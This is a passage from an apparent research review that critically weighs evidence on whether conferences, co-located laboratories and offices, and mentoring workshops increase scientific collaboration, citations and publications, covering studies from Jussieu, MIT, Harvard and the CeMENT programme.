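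The meeting probably led researchers to make more work public, which is useful to others. That doesn't show the finished papers were better, and an author who abandons one paper may write another instead. The journal rankings are more direct evidence of quality, but they cover only joint articles and measure the journal rather than the article.

The storm also removed everything at once, including talks, dinners and corridor conversations. Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* that this makes it impossible to tell which part of a conference matters. They also note that only 27 per cent of the political science papers could be traced online. Their study avoids both problems by looking at individual talks about finished papers.

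### Talks missed because of a clash

Teplitskiy and colleagues used data from Confer, an app in which conference-goers mark the papers that interest them and receive a personal timetable. Their sample has 2,481 users and 5,996 papers at 25 computer science conferences, most of them held before the pandemic. Users sometimes marked two talks in the same slot and could attend only one. Both papers were still available online, so a clash affected only whether the user could hear the talk.

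A user who marks one talk in a slot is free to attend it. With two marked talks the average chance of attending each is a half, and with three it is a third. The researchers therefore estimated:

chance that a user cites a paper = user's usual rate + paper's usual rate + τ ÷ (1 + number of clashing talks)

Here τ is the effect of being free to attend. The user's usual rate accounts for people who cite a lot, and the paper's usual rate accounts for papers that many people cite.

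Being free to attend raised the chance that a user would cite a marked paper within two years, from 2.4 to 3.9 per cent. That is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to one extra citation for every 67 marked talks. The chance that a user would cite an unmarked paper in the same session as a marked one also rose, from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, presumably because people stayed in the room. By the researchers' rough calculation, these unplanned discoveries accounted for 30 per cent of the extra citations.

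Nearly all of the effect was for papers close to the user's own work. Marked papers in the closest quarter by topic were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be cited, while there was no clear effect in the more distant half. Specialists apparently needed a conference to learn about work in their own area. That's a little surprising, but the political science results for less established authors also suggest that papers don't reach their readers without help.

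The main weakness is that users control their own timetables. Someone who badly wants to hear a talk may unmark those that clash with it, so the talks without a clash could then be the ones that users cared about most. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked this by dropping every talk without a clash, and the effect nearly tripled, to 4.3 percentage points. They suggest that younger researchers, who may mark more talks and have more to learn from them, make up more of the remaining sample. The check supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size much less certain. The data also do not show who attended each talk, so the effect of hearing a talk is probably larger than the measured effect of being free to hear it.

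Hearing a talk seems to increase citations more than collaboration. In the hurricane study, Campos and colleagues found no drop in joint papers between people assigned to the same session, but randomised trials of assigned sessions have had different results.

### Week-long conferences for about 100 people

The Gordon Research Conferences, which Chai and Freeman studied, resemble a retreat much more closely than a political science meeting with more than 4,000 people on the programme does. Each brings 80 to 150 scientists to a remote site for a week to discuss one topic. There are no parallel sessions, the afternoons are for informal activities, and participants sleep in campus dormitories.

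Chai and Freeman compared 1,254 attendees at 15 of these conferences in biology, held between 1992 and 1995, with 2,016 similar scientists who did not attend. They matched people first on research topic, then on experience, publications, collaborations and citations. Attendance raised later collaboration with attendees by 9.4 per cent among scientists who had never written with anyone at the conference, and by 19.5 per cent among those who already had a co-author there.

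Most people write no papers with other attendees in a given year, so Chai and Freeman analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of papers. The 9.4 per cent rise is in that sum, not in the number of papers. For someone who would otherwise have written none, it means about 0.09 more papers a year.

Matching cannot remove selection here, because two scientists with the same record may differ in how much they want new collaborators. Chai and Freeman tried to correct for this with instruments, which are factors that change whether people attend but have no other connection with the outcome. Their instruments were distance from the venue, career stage and similarity to the typical attendee.

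Career stage and similarity are poor choices. Senior and junior scientists collaborate differently whether or not they go to a conference, and people who work on the conference's topic are more likely to coauthor papers with attendees even if they don't go. Distance is more plausible, but Chai and Freeman accept that it could affect collaboration in ways other than through attendance.

The estimated effect depends heavily on the method. Without the instruments, the estimated increase for scientists with no earlier ties is more than tenfold. With the instruments but without splitting the sample by earlier ties, attendance had no detectable effect on collaboration between attendees. The true effect of a Gordon conference could lie almost anywhere in this range. Chai and Freeman conclude that part of the pattern reflects people using the conference to pursue collaborations they were already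 seeking.

Comparisons among attendees are not biased by differences between people who attend and people who don't, but they can still be biased by other differences among the attendees. Scientists within ten years of their first publication formed 64 per cent more collaborations with fellow attendees than senior scientists did. This is consistent with the larger citation gains of newer political scientists.

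### One storm and one discipline

The hurricane studies have the best protection against selection, but they rest on a single cancelled meeting. Campos and colleagues calculate their standard errors as though each person were independent evidence. But all 4,203 people missed the same conference, so anything else that made the 2012 group unusual would count as an effect of the storm. Only three earlier years are available for measuring how much the two meetings normally differ, so the real uncertainty is greater than the published intervals suggest.

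The two papers study the same cancellation and use the same comparison meeting, so something unusual about that year could affect both. They therefore do not independently confirm each other.

Political science may not resemble other fields. About 71 per cent of the conference papers in the citation data had a single author, and nearly half were by people with no recent publications. De Leon and McQuillin expect their findings to carry over to other social sciences, but are less sure about fields such as biomedicine. They also expect advertisement to matter more at meetings with experienced participants and no assigned discussants.

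The size of the meeting makes the results even harder to apply elsewhere. The 4,203 people on the programme form 8.8 million possible pairs, and the cancellation prevented 76 collaborations among them. A retreat for 80 people has 3,160 possible pairs, so at the same rate per pair it would create 0.03 collaborations. At the same rate per person it would create 1.4, about 50 times as many. The hurricane data don't show which estimate is closer. The rate per pair is probably too low for a retreat, because most of the 8.8 million pairs would never have spoken, whereas 80 people can all meet in a week.

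The storm also cancelled only one of many meetings in participants' careers. They could still see each other at the Midwest meeting the following April or at the American association's next one. The estimates therefore measure the effect of one more conference on people who already attend several. The first meeting in a field that has none could have a much larger effect.

### Whether other work replaced the lost papers

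If people who missed the meeting wrote with someone else instead, the field may have lost little. Campos and colleagues tested whether they did by counting everything the participants published in the same two-year window.

| Published papers per person | Change after the cancellation |
|---|---|
| With someone on the same programme | −0.024 |
| With co-authors who were not on it | +0.018 |
| Alone | −0.005 |
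| All papers | −0.010 |

On these figures, papers with other co-authors replaced about three-quarters of the joint papers that participants lost. But none of the four changes is statistically significant. The interval for all papers runs from a loss of 0.05 per person to a gain of 0.03, so participants may have replaced all of the lost joint papers or none of them.

The number of new co-authors per person did not fall either. People found fewer of them among those on the conference programme but apparently found others elsewhere.

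The Gordon conferences show a similar pattern. Chai and Freeman estimate that attending raised a scientist's total number of collaborations by 2.1 per cent, an estimate they could not distinguish from zero. They had not expected a large change, and argue that the choice of collaborators matters more than the number.

When two talks clash, a user who hears one misses the other, so one paper may gain a citation at the other's expense. The study of computer science conferences did not measure whether users cited more papers in total or drew on better ones.

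After the storm, the articles that participants wrote with one another appeared in lower-ranked journals, which suggests that better partners might make a conference worthwhile even if the number of papers stays the same. But when the economists counted all of the participants' later papers and adjusted for quality, they did not find that the cancellation had reduced output.

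## Studies of laboratories and offices that were moved

Colleagues in the same building can meet every day for years, rather than for the few days of a conference. Researchers usually have some choice over their neighbours, but Catalini studied an exception at Jussieu, the Paris science campus where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move over a period of 17 years.

### The moves at Jussieu

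The French government banned asbestos from public buildings in 1996. Builders had used it throughout Jussieu, so from 1997 a separate public body cleared the campus section by section, in five large waves of moves. Laboratories often had to leave at short notice and had little say over where they went. The public body was mainly concerned with the cost and difficulty of the work, and many laboratories complained.

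The core of the campus is a grid of towers joined by corridor buildings, and Catalini counts two laboratories as co-located if they were in the same tower or corridor building. By 2010, when the data end, the moves had brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. The main outcome is whether a pair published a paper together in a given year. The estimate comes from a difference-in-differences regression on papers published since 1980:

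chance of a joint paper (i, j, t) = γ(i, j) + δ(t) + β × SameBuilding(i, j, t)

Here γ is the pair effect and δ is the year effect, as in the regression for chemists. "SameBuilding" is 1 while the moves place both members of the pair in the same building, so β is the effect of sharing a building.

Laboratories were not assigned to rooms at random, so Catalini looked for signs that they had influenced where they went. Before the moves, laboratories that shared a building were 2.75 times more likely to write papers together than those that didn't. During the moves, the difference shrank to 14 per cent and was no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if the planners ignored who worked with whom. The number of joint papers also did not start to rise before a pair moved together.

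These checks would detect laboratories that asked to be near existing partners, but they are less likely to detect those that asked to be near people they hoped to work with, because publication records don't show planned collaborations. The complaints suggest that few laboratories got the locations they asked for.

### How much collaboration rose

Sharing a building raised a pair's chance of writing together in a given year by 1.46 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 2.5). The baseline rate across all pairs was about 0.4 per cent. Catalini reports that co-location made collaboration "3.5 times" more likely, which is the gain divided by the baseline rate. A pair that started at the average would go from 0.4 to only about 1.9 per cent.

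If all 383 pairs shared a building at once, the campus, which has 3,750 research-active professors, would gain five or six collaborating pairs a year. These small numbers also make the evidence thin. The average pair moved into the same building in about 2004, which leaves roughly 2,700 pair-years of sharing a building before the data end, and fewer if some pairs later separated. The total estimated gain over that time is about 40 extra pair-years with a joint paper.

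Among the 587 pairs that wrote together at some point, joint papers rose to about 2.5 times their earlier rate. In the same kind of regression, chemists' joint papers rose to 1.66 times their earlier rate after Southwest introduced cheap flights. For laboratories whose floor Catalini knew, sharing a floor had about twice the effect of sharing a building.

Gains took at least two years to appear after a move and then grew gradually. Part of the delay is the time it takes to do research and publish it. An evaluation that stopped after 18 months would have shown no effect from the new neighbours.

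### Laboratories that moved apart

If the search-cost account is right, separation should make little difference to joint work. The Jussieu data are consistent with this, but also with separation cutting joint papers by half. The chance that a separated pair wrote together rose by 1.0 percentage point (interval −0.7 to +2.8). Among pairs that wrote together at some point, the number of joint papers fell by 36 per cent (interval −66 to +18 per cent).

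The distances were also small. Clancy points out that, at worst, a pair was separated by a move across campus, and no two laboratories in the data were more than 450 metres apart. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, cites only one study on whether governments should try to keep clusters of researchers together.

Even a short walk between offices can reduce the feedback coworkers give each other. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2025) studied software engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams worked in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Engineers whose whole team was in one building received more comments on their code, and most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. The split teams exchanged about as little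 feedback as teams spread across different states.

If laboratories behave in the same way, the separated pairs at Jussieu lost most of their casual contact but could still walk over for a planned meeting. Collaborators in different cities can't do that, so their joint work could suffer more.

### Shared influences and the quality of joint papers

Neighbouring laboratories also influenced each other's separate work. Catalini measured the overlap between the reference lists in their separate papers on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and the average was 0.17. Five or more years after two laboratories became neighbours, their lists were 20 per cent more similar. Neighbours were also more likely to start publishing in journals new to them but familiar to the other laboratory.

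Laboratories that moved apart became less alike in what they cited, even though they had been unusually similar just before the move. Separation therefore had a clearer effect on the laboratories' influence on each other than on their joint papers. Perhaps two groups can continue a project by arrangement, but need to see each other often to keep up with each other's reading. Catalini suggests that the drift may eventually be useful, because groups that have developed differently have more to offer each other.

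Catalini tested the prediction that contact produces both more weak papers and more excellent ones by sorting joint papers into quarters according to how their citations compared with those of other papers from the same year. The figures below are changes in the number of papers per pair, in years when the pair wrote together.

| Citations | After moving together | After moving apart |
|---|---|---|
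| Top quarter | +0.43* | −0.34* |
| Second-highest quarter | −0.39 | +0.37 |
| Second-lowest quarter | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Bottom quarter | +0.21 | −0.12 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

After a pair moved close together, more papers ranked in both the top and bottom quarters, but only the rise at the top is distinguishable from chance. The rise at the bottom may be understated because abandoned projects never become papers. Pairs produced fewer top papers after they were separated, so researchers who meet briefly and then work remotely for years may keep collaborating but have a lower chance of an outstanding result.

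This analysis mostly covers established partners. It compares each pair with itself, using only years when the pair published together, so a pair that wrote together only while sharing a building adds nothing to the estimate. The analysis therefore provides little evidence about how good the new partnerships were.

### Collaboration lost elsewhere on campus

As in the burst pipe example, the entire gain of 1.46 points could be displacement. The data contain about 9,500 pairs of laboratories in an average year, so losing five or six collaborations among the other pairs would hardly change the estimate.

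Catalini therefore also examined each laboratory's work as a whole, measuring the share of campus affiliations on its papers that belonged to other laboratories. The table gives the change in this share, in percentage points, during the years when a laboratory was away from its original location.

| Other laboratories on campus | In the same building | Elsewhere on campus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
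| Earlier partners | +0.30 | −0.65 | −0.35 |
| New partners | +1.25* | −3.00* | −1.75* |
| All | +1.55* | −3.65* | −2.10* |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

After the moves, laboratories did more of their work with new neighbours, but this gain was less than half the loss of work with laboratories elsewhere on campus. Most of the loss came from fewer new partnerships between buildings. The share of work done within a single laboratory rose, and Catalini suggests this was because the moves gave laboratories worse neighbours than they would have chosen.

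The share of papers that are joint can fall while their number rises. If a laboratory publishes 10 papers a year, 2 of them with other laboratories on campus, its joint share is 20 per cent. If it later publishes 20 a year, 3 of them joint, the share falls to 15 per cent.

Output rose during the moves by about 11 publications per laboratory per year, while citations per paper did not change. The laboratories in the data averaged only about 10 papers a year, so the estimate implies that moving roughly doubled output. That is hard to believe, especially since one scientist told Catalini that about a year of work had been lost to the moves over a decade.

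This comparison is much weaker than the one between pairs. It sets laboratories away from their original sites against those that had not yet left or had already returned. The planners first moved groups that were easy to move, such as theoretical mathematicians and computer scientists, and left those with heavy equipment until later. The regression adjusts for the average growth in publications each year, but a laboratory that happened to grow faster than average while it was away would appear to have benefited from the move. Better premises or a change in the type of research could also have raised output.

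Catalini therefore treats these results as descriptive. The losses elsewhere on campus come from the same kind of comparison, so the same caution applies. They are a reason to suspect displacement, but they aren't enough to determine how much occurred.

Other studies also find that moving changes people's collaborators more than their output. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) finds that when professors change university, the share of their collaborators who are new rises by about two percentage points, while their publications and citations stay close to their earlier trend.

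Contact also takes time away from people's own work. At the online retailer, Emanuel and colleagues found that experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues, probably because they were giving more feedback. Younger and newer engineers received more feedback and produced better code. For a research group, that may be a good use of senior people's time, but a count of collaborations doesn't include the work they would otherwise have done.

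### Renovations at MIT

Salazar Miranda and Claudel (2021), in *Spatial proximity matters*, studied a similar set of moves at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 2005 and 2015, administrators relocated researchers because of renovations and new buildings. About 7,000 pairs of researchers who already worked at MIT came to share a building for the first time. The study compares them with pairs who never shared one.

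In the version closest to Catalini's, sharing a building raised a pair's chance of writing together in a given year by 0.2 percentage points. The Jussieu figure is seven times as large, but it is for pairs of laboratories, and each pair of laboratories contains many possible pairs of people.

Salazar Miranda and Claudel also found that the gain rose from 0.8 papers per hundred pairs in the year of the move to 2.7 three years later, then fell to 1.85 after five years. The peak at three years fits the slow rise at Jussieu.

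The immediate gain is harder to explain. Salazar Miranda and Claudel use a figure of about a year for the average time from submission to publication, so most papers published in the year of the move must have been well under way before it. The gain in that year shrinks to 0.37 papers per hundred pairs when the comparison pairs have similar departments and histories of collaboration. Joint papers had not been rising before the move, which is evidence against strong selection, but some people may have moved into the same building because they had already started working together.

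Salazar Miranda and Claudel acknowledge that researchers who collaborate more in their new building may collaborate less elsewhere on campus, which they did not measure. The pair-level analysis at Jussieu has the same limitation.

### Start-ups in a shared office

Being in the same building may not be close enough. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied 251 start-ups that rented rooms in one of the largest shared offices for technology companies in the United States. Managers offered each vacant room to the next company on a waiting list, giving priority to technology companies and local ones. An earlier version, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, called this assignment random, but the final version uses the weaker term "exogenous", meaning that the companies did not control it. Pairs of companies in nearby rooms were no more alike than pairs in distant ones,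 which supports the claim that the assignment was exogenous.

The outcome is whether a start-up adopted a web technology, such as an error-tracking tool, that another company on its floor already used. Adoption was 2.5 percentage points more likely if the two companies' rooms were within 20 metres' walk of each other. Companies on the same floor but further apart influenced each other no more than companies on different floors.

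Kitchens and other common areas extended this range. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, companies 21 to 30 metres apart influenced each other only if the shortest path between them ran through a common area. Adoption was then over 4 percentage points more likely. Proximity mattered more when there were many tools to choose from or when the type of tool was new to the company, and it made no detectable difference when there were few options. This suggests that neighbours passed on useful experience, since a company needs advice most when the choice is difficult.

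Choosing a software tool is a much smaller step than starting a research project. A company that copies its neighbour's tool might otherwise have bought a different one that worked just as well. Roche and colleagues also looked at whether start-ups raised money. Those that attended the building's weekly lunches and had a moderately diverse set of neighbours did best. But companies chose whether to attend the lunches, and founders who like meeting people may also be better at finding investors.

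### Similar and dissimilar neighbours

A hub can bring together people who work on the same problem or people who would otherwise never meet. At Jussieu, the gain seemed to come mostly from pairs that worked on different topics. Catalini divided pairs by how similar their keywords were before the moves. Sharing a building raised the chance of joint work by 1.8 percentage points for dissimilar pairs and by 0.6 points for similar ones. Dividing pairs by how similar their cited references were gave increases of 1.5 and 0.1 points, respectively.

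The search-cost account predicts this pattern, but the gains for dissimilar pairs are significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimates for similar pairs are so imprecise that the true effect could be just as large as for dissimilar pairs.

In the shared office, being close raised adoption by 3.7 points among companies in different markets and by about 1.4 points among companies that shared an industry or a type of customer. Dissimilar neighbours influenced each other most when they also attended the same lunches. Left to themselves, however, they were somewhat less likely than similar neighbours to arrive at lunch together.

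Studies of two other workplaces suggest the opposite. At MIT, Salazar Miranda and Claudel found that moving two people into the same building produced about 0.5 more papers per hundred pairs if they worked in the same field than if they worked in unrelated fields. In *Space and Structure*, Reif, Lecuona Torras and Cummings (2026) studied a company that assigned desks almost at random after its headquarters moved. Sitting close together increased work-related interaction more for people in the same unit than for people in different units. People who sat near their supervisors interacted less with other units, perhaps because they wanted to look busy with their own unit's work. *Physical Collocation and Work-Related Interactions in Hierarchical Organizations*, a set of slides by Lecuona and Cummings apparently about the same move, describes a headquarters of about 150 people.

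The studies may conflict partly because they define similarity differently. The MIT study sorts everyone into 11 broad disciplines, so two engineers count as similar even if one designs bridges and the other batteries. In the Jussieu study, the same pair would probably count as dissimilar because their papers would share few keywords. The best new partners may be people with enough common ground to work together but too little to have met already, though none of the studies tests this directly. The company study also measures interaction, which colleagues in the same unit need for their daily work whether or not it leads to new ideas.

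New neighbours could help even when they never work together. *Learning-by-Moving* (Lee, 2019) studied an e-commerce company that rearranged its workspaces, and its results were consistent with the idea that changing who sits near whom leads individuals to try new things.

### Distance and citations at Harvard

Most evidence on proximity comes from places where nobody moved. Lee, Brownstein and colleagues examined about 35,000 biomedical papers with at least one Harvard author, many of them at the Longwood medical campus in Boston, in *Does Collocation Inform the Impact of Collaboration?* (2010). Fifteen undergraduates used floor plans, staff directories and visits to find the offices of 7,300 Harvard authors, according to Harvard Magazine's *"Water cooler" effect may improve scientific research*.

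Papers received more citations when the first and last authors worked closer together. In biomedicine, the first author is typically a student or junior researcher who did much of the work, and the last is the senior scientist who led it. The distance between other authors had no such relationship with citations. Papers with four or fewer authors had 45 per cent more citations when the authors shared a building than when they were in different buildings.

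The link between proximity and citations may reflect differences in the kind of research being done. A first and last author in the same building often belong to the same laboratory, whereas those in different buildings are more likely to be running a joint project between groups. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that investigators may keep their most promising projects within their own laboratory. If so, the quality of the idea determines whether the authors share a building, and moving them closer together would not increase citations.

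The correlation still shows that close collaboration is common among highly cited papers, and it suggests that the relationship between the junior researcher and the senior scientist is a good place to look for an effect. The lack of a pattern for other authors also counts against the simplest form of selection, in which the best scientists work in compact buildings, so every kind of closeness goes with more citations. But a university can't use the 45 per cent gap to estimate how much it would gain by moving people.

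An earlier MIT study, *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT*, found that joint papers and patents became steadily rarer with distance, even between departments. In the later study, researchers in the same building wrote 1.77 more joint papers per hundred pairs each year than researchers in different buildings. The difference fell to 0.79 when each pair was compared with itself before and after a move. Also allowing for the previous year's collaboration gave a long-run effect of about 0.59. Selection thus accounted for more than half of the original gap, and perhaps two-thirds.

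Surveys of influence have the same limitation. Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance*, asked scientists how much the works they cited had influenced them, and found that influence was strongly associated with being at the same institution as the cited author. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) reports that the association was strongest between people in different fields, which fits the Jussieu result. But universities also hire people whose work their existing staff admire, which could explain part of the association.

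Even the correlation between distance and citations does not hold in every field. Clancy describes a study by Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2015) of 126,000 papers in particle physics, nanoscience and biotechnology. Among papers whose authors were all in the United States, those by distant co-authors were cited as often as those by nearby ones in two of the three fields. Most co-authors, however, had first met when they were in the same place, usually as colleagues or as adviser and student.

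## Randomised trials of short meetings and workshops

Randomised trials assign participants to meetings by chance, so their estimates do not need the parallel-trends assumption required for the non-random relocations at Jussieu and MIT. Few such trials involve working scientists. The two most informative tested 90-minute poster sessions at Harvard Medical School and a two-day mentoring workshop for women economists.

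### An evening of posters at Harvard

In November 2011, Harvard offered its life scientists up to 15 grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as magnetic resonance scans. Each application had to include someone who had attended one of three evening symposia, which let Boudreau and colleagues decide who met whom.

The 402 participants were assigned at random to one of four rooms on one of three nights, excluding dates they could not make. Each room held 28 to 43 people. The organisers had put up a poster for each person, with short answers to three questions: what they wanted to find out, why it mattered, and what they needed. For 45 minutes, half the room stood by their posters while the other half walked round. Everyone from all four rooms then mixed over refreshments for 15 minutes before the two halves swapped roles.

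Afterwards, every participant received a booklet with the posters and contact details of everyone from all three nights. The trial therefore measures what people gain from being in a room together beyond what they could learn from the booklet.

### Eight more joint applications

Of the 19,962 pairs who came on the same night but sat in different rooms, 33 (0.16 per cent) applied for a grant together. Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28 per cent) did. Boudreau and colleagues report this difference of 0.12 percentage points as a 75 per cent increase over the rate for pairs in different rooms. At that rate, 11 of the pairs who shared a room would have applied together anyway, so the sessions produced about 8 more, or about one extra pair in 800.

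The 75 per cent comes from rounded figures, and the exact counts give 71 per cent. The uncertainty is a larger problem. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 112 per cent, but they report that the main estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means the interval should include zero. Their standard error implies a range from a fall of about 10 per cent to a rise of about 160 per cent.

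Random assignment also does not rule out displacement. According to a post on the World Bank's blog, whether two people team up may depend on who else is in the room, since one of them may see a better project on the next poster. The pairs in different rooms involve the same 402 people, so a new partner in the room may replace one from another room. If the rooms had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 pairs that applied together would have been in the same room and 39 in different rooms. The researchers observed 19 and 33, a difference that could arise if 6 collaborations within rooms replaced 6 across rooms, with no increase in the total.

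Boudreau and colleagues think competition for partners had little effect, because joint applications were rare and people could be co-investigators on any number of them. That is reasonable, but people's time was still limited. Also, two-thirds of the 224 applications included only one person from the symposium, so new partners could have replaced colleagues who had not attended.

More grant applications also do not necessarily lead to more research findings. Every application needed at least two applicants, so anyone who wanted the money had to find a partner. About 175 applications competed for the 15 main grants, and at that rate eight more applications would lead to less than one funded project. Reviewers, who did not know who had applied, gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not. The sessions therefore seem to have produced more applications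 of about the same quality. Boudreau and colleagues describe themselves as "agnostic" about the effect on scientific productivity, because the time spent at such events could be used in other ways. Innovation Growth Lab's database lists the trial's costs as not available.

### Similar specialists and earlier acquaintances

The whole gain came from pairs interested in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The approximate counts below were calculated from the percentages in the published paper.

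| Pairs who applied together | Different rooms | Same room |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 9 of 2,380 (0.38%) | 11 of 820 (1.33%) |
| Different clinical areas | 24 of 17,590 (0.14%) | 8 of 5,880 (0.14%) |

Boudreau and colleagues say the rate for the same clinical area rose from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent, but 0.94 percentage points is the increase, not the final rate.

Chance may have exaggerated the difference, because there were only eleven pairs, and clinical area was the only one of seven characteristics that clearly mattered when the researchers tested them one at a time. The result fits the study of clashing talks, in which people gained most from hearing about work close to their own, but at Jussieu the gain seemed larger for laboratories that worked on different topics.

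Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists knew surprisingly little about which of their peers wanted to work on what. This is plausible in a system with 17 affiliated hospitals and institutes and more than 11,000 faculty. Two neurologists may also find it easier to turn a short conversation into a proposal, or doctors may find it too difficult to work outside their own specialty. Only the first explanation is about the difficulty of finding collaborators.

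In an earlier version of the study, *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration*, Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues (2012) reported that sharing a room had a larger effect on people who had already published together, and suggested that the evening revived dormant partnerships. They also found a larger effect on pairs that included a woman. In the published version, neither difference is significant at the 5 per cent level. Only six of the 52 pairs who applied together had published together before, and only two of those six had shared a room, so the trial can't show whether such meetings help past co-authors more than other pairs.

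### Joint papers over the next six years

Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the same scientists' publications from 2013 to 2018. They also had data from electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face within a metre. The badges worked for 306 participants, who form 15,817 pairs. Correlations in the paper imply that, in a session designed for mixing, about one in six pairs in the same room talked for at least a minute, compared with one in twenty pairs in different rooms.

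On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on joint papers. The estimate is a fall of 0.007 papers per pair over six years, with an interval from −0.035 to +0.021, compared with an average of 0.031 papers per pair. The extra grant applications may still have led to papers. Pairs who applied together later wrote about two more joint papers than other pairs, so a rise of 0.12 percentage points in joint applications would add only about 0.003 papers per pair, which is too small to detect in these data.

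Lane and colleagues' best-known result is that pairs with some common interests wrote 1.2 more papers together if they talked, but the evidence for it is weak. The interval for the gain runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers, and only 1.9 per cent of pairs had "some common interests", meaning that their clinical areas partly overlapped. This could happen only if at least one of the two people had named two areas, and only about 4 per cent of the statements of interest (around 13 people) did so.

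Lane and colleagues used room assignment as an instrument for talking. In effect, this divides the difference between pairs who shared a room and pairs who didn't by the share of pairs who talked because they shared a room. That share is only about 13 percentage points, so the method magnifies small differences, and the estimates for talking are six to eight times as large as those for sharing a room. The calculation assumes that sharing a room matters only through conversations of at least a minute, although people could also read posters or listen to others.

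The estimates for people in the same clinical area are implausible. They imply that talking reduced joint papers by about one per pair, although such pairs wrote only about 0.1 papers together on average. They also imply that talking reduced the number of times these pairs cited each other from 0.9 to −2.2, which is impossible. Lane and colleagues say in their abstract that these pairs cited each other "between three and seven times less", but the underlying figures are differences in citation counts, not ratios. Lane and colleagues suggest that close competitors may avoid citing each other. The data might support a small effect of that kind, but not one of this size.

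The evidence that people learned from each other is somewhat better. Librarians and software label biomedical papers with standard keywords, so Lane and colleagues could count how often one scientist's papers began to carry a keyword that only the other's had carried before the symposium. Among the third of all pairs who already had 3 to 11 keywords in common, talking raised the share of these borrowed keywords in the pair's later papers from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent. The increase is about six keywords per scientist, roughly the number on a single paper. Talking made no clear difference to pairs with fewer or more keywords in common. This pattern fits the idea that the best new contacts are neither too alike nor too different.

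The two Harvard papers seem to disagree about specialists in the same area, who applied for more grants together but did not later write more papers together. Lane and colleagues argue that similar people can agree quickly on a proposal before a deadline, but a partner with different expertise becomes more useful over several years. The slow gains between dissimilar laboratories at Jussieu are consistent with this. But the contrast depends on 11 joint applications and on estimates that are partly impossible, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

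### A mentoring workshop with a lottery

CeMENT is the American Economic Association's mentoring programme for women economists early in their careers. Its workshop for those at research universities lasts two days and takes place alongside the association's annual meeting. Groups of four or five participants work with one or two senior women in the same field. Each participant circulates a paper or grant proposal beforehand and gets about an hour of comments on it. Between these sessions, panels of mentors discuss publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and work-life balance.

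From 2004 to 2014, the organisers used a lottery because they had more applicants than places. They grouped eligible applicants by field and drew names within each group, so five of the eight applicants in a field might get a place, for example. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reports early results from the first three workshops. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) covers 365 applicants to all six workshops, who were followed for between 4 and 14 years.

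Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 28 attended a later workshop. Ginther and colleagues accounted for this by using the original draw as an instrument for attendance. The figures below come from their revised paper, which corrected a data error.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of attending | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 | +0.4 to +2.8 |
| Papers in the top five journals | 0.32 | +0.22 | +0.02 to +0.42 |
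| Federal research grants | 0.27 | +0.15 | −0.03 to +0.33 |
| In a tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11 points | 0 to +22 |
| Tenured at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 points | +1 to +17 |
| Tenured at an unranked institution | 19% | −12 points | −22 to −2 |
| Tenured anywhere | 55% | −5 points | −17 to +6 |

The rise in publications is the best supported of these results. Ginther and colleagues also call the rise in grants significant, but its confidence interval includes zero. The workshop led more women to get tenure at highly ranked institutions and fewer at unranked ones, with no detectable change in whether they got tenure at all.

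The publication figure is stronger evidence than a count of new pairs because it covers everything a woman wrote before tenure, which puts it on the fourth rung of the ladder.

The effect on the field is harder to judge. Leading journals have limited space and leading departments have few tenured posts, so some of the gains probably came at the expense of other economists. Joint papers also count in full for each woman, which may inflate the measured gain.

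### The effect of meeting and the effect of mentoring

The women who lost the draw received neither the meeting nor the mentoring, so comparing them with the winners can't separate the effects of the two. One possible effect of meeting is that participants begin to work together, but Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, found that they rarely did. Their data cover 512 applicants to eight workshops between 2004 and 2016, who published 3,161 papers before tenure. Only 20 of these came from collaborations formed at a workshop, 13 between participants and 7 with mentors.

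Yet attending added about three co-authors per woman, a rise of 51 per cent. The figure hardly changed when Ginther and Na excluded papers written with people from the workshop, so the new co-authors came from elsewhere. The workshop may have taught women how to find collaborators, or given them the confidence to approach people. Some may have attracted co-authors because they were publishing more. None of these explanations involves the workshop introducing future co-authors to each other, which is the effect the Harvard trial measured.

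Ginther and Na also compared women with the same number of co-authors. Attending then raised publications by 0.57, compared with 1.6 without this adjustment, while the gain in top journals did not shrink. They conclude that information and advice account for part of the benefit. The comparison can't measure that part exactly, because the workshop itself changed the number of co-authors, and women who gained three co-authors after attending may differ from those who gained three without it. The small number of joint papers is better evidence, because it needs no such adjustment.

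Mentoring therefore looks more important than finding partners, but it may depend on meeting in person. Ginther and colleagues know of many participants who stayed in touch for years and relied on each other for support and advice. People might not have formed such lasting ties from the same comments sent by email. Still, the result supports workshops where senior researchers read and discuss junior researchers' work much more than it supports gatherings in general. The citation losses of less established authors after the cancelled political science meeting also support this conclusion.

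### Trials of longer events and paid collaborations

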